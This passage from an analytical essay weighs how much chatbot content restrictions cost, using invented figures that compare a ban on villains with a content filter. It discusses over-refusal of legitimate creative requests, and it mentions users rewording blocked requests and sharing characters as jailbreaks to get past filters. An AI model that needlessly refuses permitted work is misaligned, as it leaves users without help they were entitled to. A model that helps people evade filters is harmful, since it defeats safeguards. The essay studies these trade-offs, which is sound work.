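A restriction can make a chatbot's writing worse even if its false-refusal rate stays the same. For example, a chatbot might refuse 1% of harmless requests for a monologue both before and after the restriction, while readers who don't know which version is which prefer the old monologues in 70 of 100 pairs. A developer could run this comparison with the same model and requests, changing only the restriction, so that differences between models don't affect the result.

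The test requests should include some that only make sense in a particular voice. For example, a test could ask the chatbot to play a bullying manager for the user to rehearse against, and have readers judge whether the manager was hard to deal with, as well as whether the chatbot complied. The test could also record how many messages a user needed to get a usable answer, because refusal rates and scores for the final text leave out the time people spend rewording their requests.

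### Refusals per harmful answer prevented

To judge whether a restriction is worth its cost, a developer can compare the legitimate requests it refuses with the harmful answers it prevents. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the false-refusal rate and *b* the share of harmful requests that the restriction blocks. Some people reword a blocked request and get their answer anyway, so let *s* be the share of blocked requests that succeed this way. The number of legitimate requests refused for each harmful answer prevented is then

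(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* · *b* · (1 − *s*)).

In an invented example, a storytelling app gets 100,000 requests for villains, of which 200 (0.2%) are attempts to get prohibited instructions. If the app bans villains and enforces the ban perfectly, it blocks all 200 attempts, but 120 (60%) succeed after users reword them, so the ban prevents 80 harmful answers. The app also refuses all 99,800 legitimate requests, or about 1,248 for each harmful answer prevented.

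Now suppose the app allows villains and uses a content filter that catches 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others. The filter blocks 140 attempts, but 84 of those succeed later, so it prevents 56 harmful answers. It also refuses 499 legitimate requests, or about 9 for each harmful answer prevented. The table shows how both results change with how often rewording succeeds.

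| Blocked attempts that succeed after rewording | Ban: legitimate requests refused per harmful answer prevented | Filter: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 499 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 713 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 1,248 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 4,990 | 36 |

If rewording defeats both methods equally often, then with these inputs the ban refuses 140 times as many legitimate requests as the filter for the same benefit, whatever that rate is. In practice, the content filter is probably harder to get around, because users can evade a ban on villains by asking for the instructions in another voice, but to evade the filter they have to disguise the instructions themselves. Even if nobody could get around the ban, the filter would refuse fewer legitimate requests for the same benefit unless rewording defeated it more than 99.3% of the time.

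The results depend far more on how common misuse is. Suppose people share one character as a jailbreak, and half of all requests for it are harmful. Even if rewording got around the ban 60% of the time, banning that character would refuse only 2.5 legitimate requests for each harmful answer prevented, compared with 1,248 for a ban on all villains.

Developers could estimate most of these inputs from their own records, but *f* is easy to get wrong. It should be the rate for real requests of the kind the restriction covers. Using the 23.6% of hard *OR-Bench* prompts that Opus 5 and its classifier failed to answer would make the filter's result about 421 instead of 9.

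#### How severity changes the answer

The ratio treats all harmful answers as equally bad and doesn't show how many get through. In the example, the ban prevents 80 harmful answers and the filter prevents 56. Choosing the ban over the filter would therefore prevent 24 more harmful answers but refuse 99,301 more legitimate requests, or about 4,138 for each additional harmful answer prevented. This figure is more useful than either ratio for choosing between the two methods.

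Whether 4,138 refusals are too many depends on the harm they prevent. If each refusal wastes five minutes of a user's time, users lose about 345 hours for each additional harmful answer the ban prevents. Few people would accept that loss to prevent a crude joke about a politician. If one harmful answer in a thousand led to a death, users would lose about 39 years, five minutes at a time, for each life saved. Many people would accept that, especially if a single answer could help someone kill thousands. But if only one answer in 100,000 led to a death, users would lose about 3,900 years for each life saved, and the developer could probably save more lives by working on something else.

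Nobody knows these probabilities well. Most people who get a dangerous answer do nothing with it, and some could have found the same information in a library. The five minutes is also an average over very different losses. A bored user loses less than that when a joke fails, while a survivor loses far more when an app cuts off her testimony.

### Should a developer use a blunt restriction in the meantime?

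People who defend blunt restrictions can point out that the better methods are largely unproven. The example assumes that its filter catches 70% of harmful requests. A real filter might catch 70% in the developer's own tests but far fewer once attackers had studied it, and the developer might not learn this until after the harm was done. A ban on a type of character is easier to check, and the developer can lift it once there is good evidence that the filter works.

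Supporters of these restrictions can also point to harm that may already have occurred. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes lawsuits alleging that Google, OpenAI and other companies designed chatbots that led users to harm themselves. A court may reject those claims, but if they are true, these users lost far more than a novelist does when she has to write a villain's scene herself or use another tool.

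A blunt restriction burdens honest users most, because the people it targets have more reason to reword their requests. Suppose that 180 of the 200 harmful requests in the example come from merely curious people and 20 from determined ones, and that after rewording, 56% of the first group's requests succeed and 95% of the second's. About 60% of the harmful requests still succeed, as before. The ban blocks about 79 answers to curious people and one to a determined person, while refusing 99,800 requests from honest users.

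This objection is strong when the danger comes from people who plan ahead, such as someone who wants to build a weapon. It is weaker for self-harm, where a person may act on an impulse that passes, and a refusal they could have got around in ten minutes might still protect them. It also doesn't apply to children in a romantic role-play, where the role-play itself is the harm. A developer could therefore defend a blunt restriction for only some of these cases, even if the error rates were the same in all of them.

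Critics of blunt restrictions also doubt that they will really be temporary. Honest users have no say in when a restriction ends, and the company notices lawsuits more readily than stories that were never written. Microsoft relaxed its cap on Bing's conversations within weeks, but it had a search engine to promote and many users asking for longer chats, and a small group of horror writers has less influence. Defenders could answer this objection by setting a review date and publishing the false-refusal rate until then.

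Some of these losses do nothing for safety, so a developer could prevent them whichever side is right. Google could refund the quota when its filter blocks an answer, and could give app makers a few weeks to test a new model before it replaces the old one. OpenAI could say which authors ChatGPT won't imitate. Someone looking for prohibited content would learn little from these changes that they couldn't learn from a first refusal.
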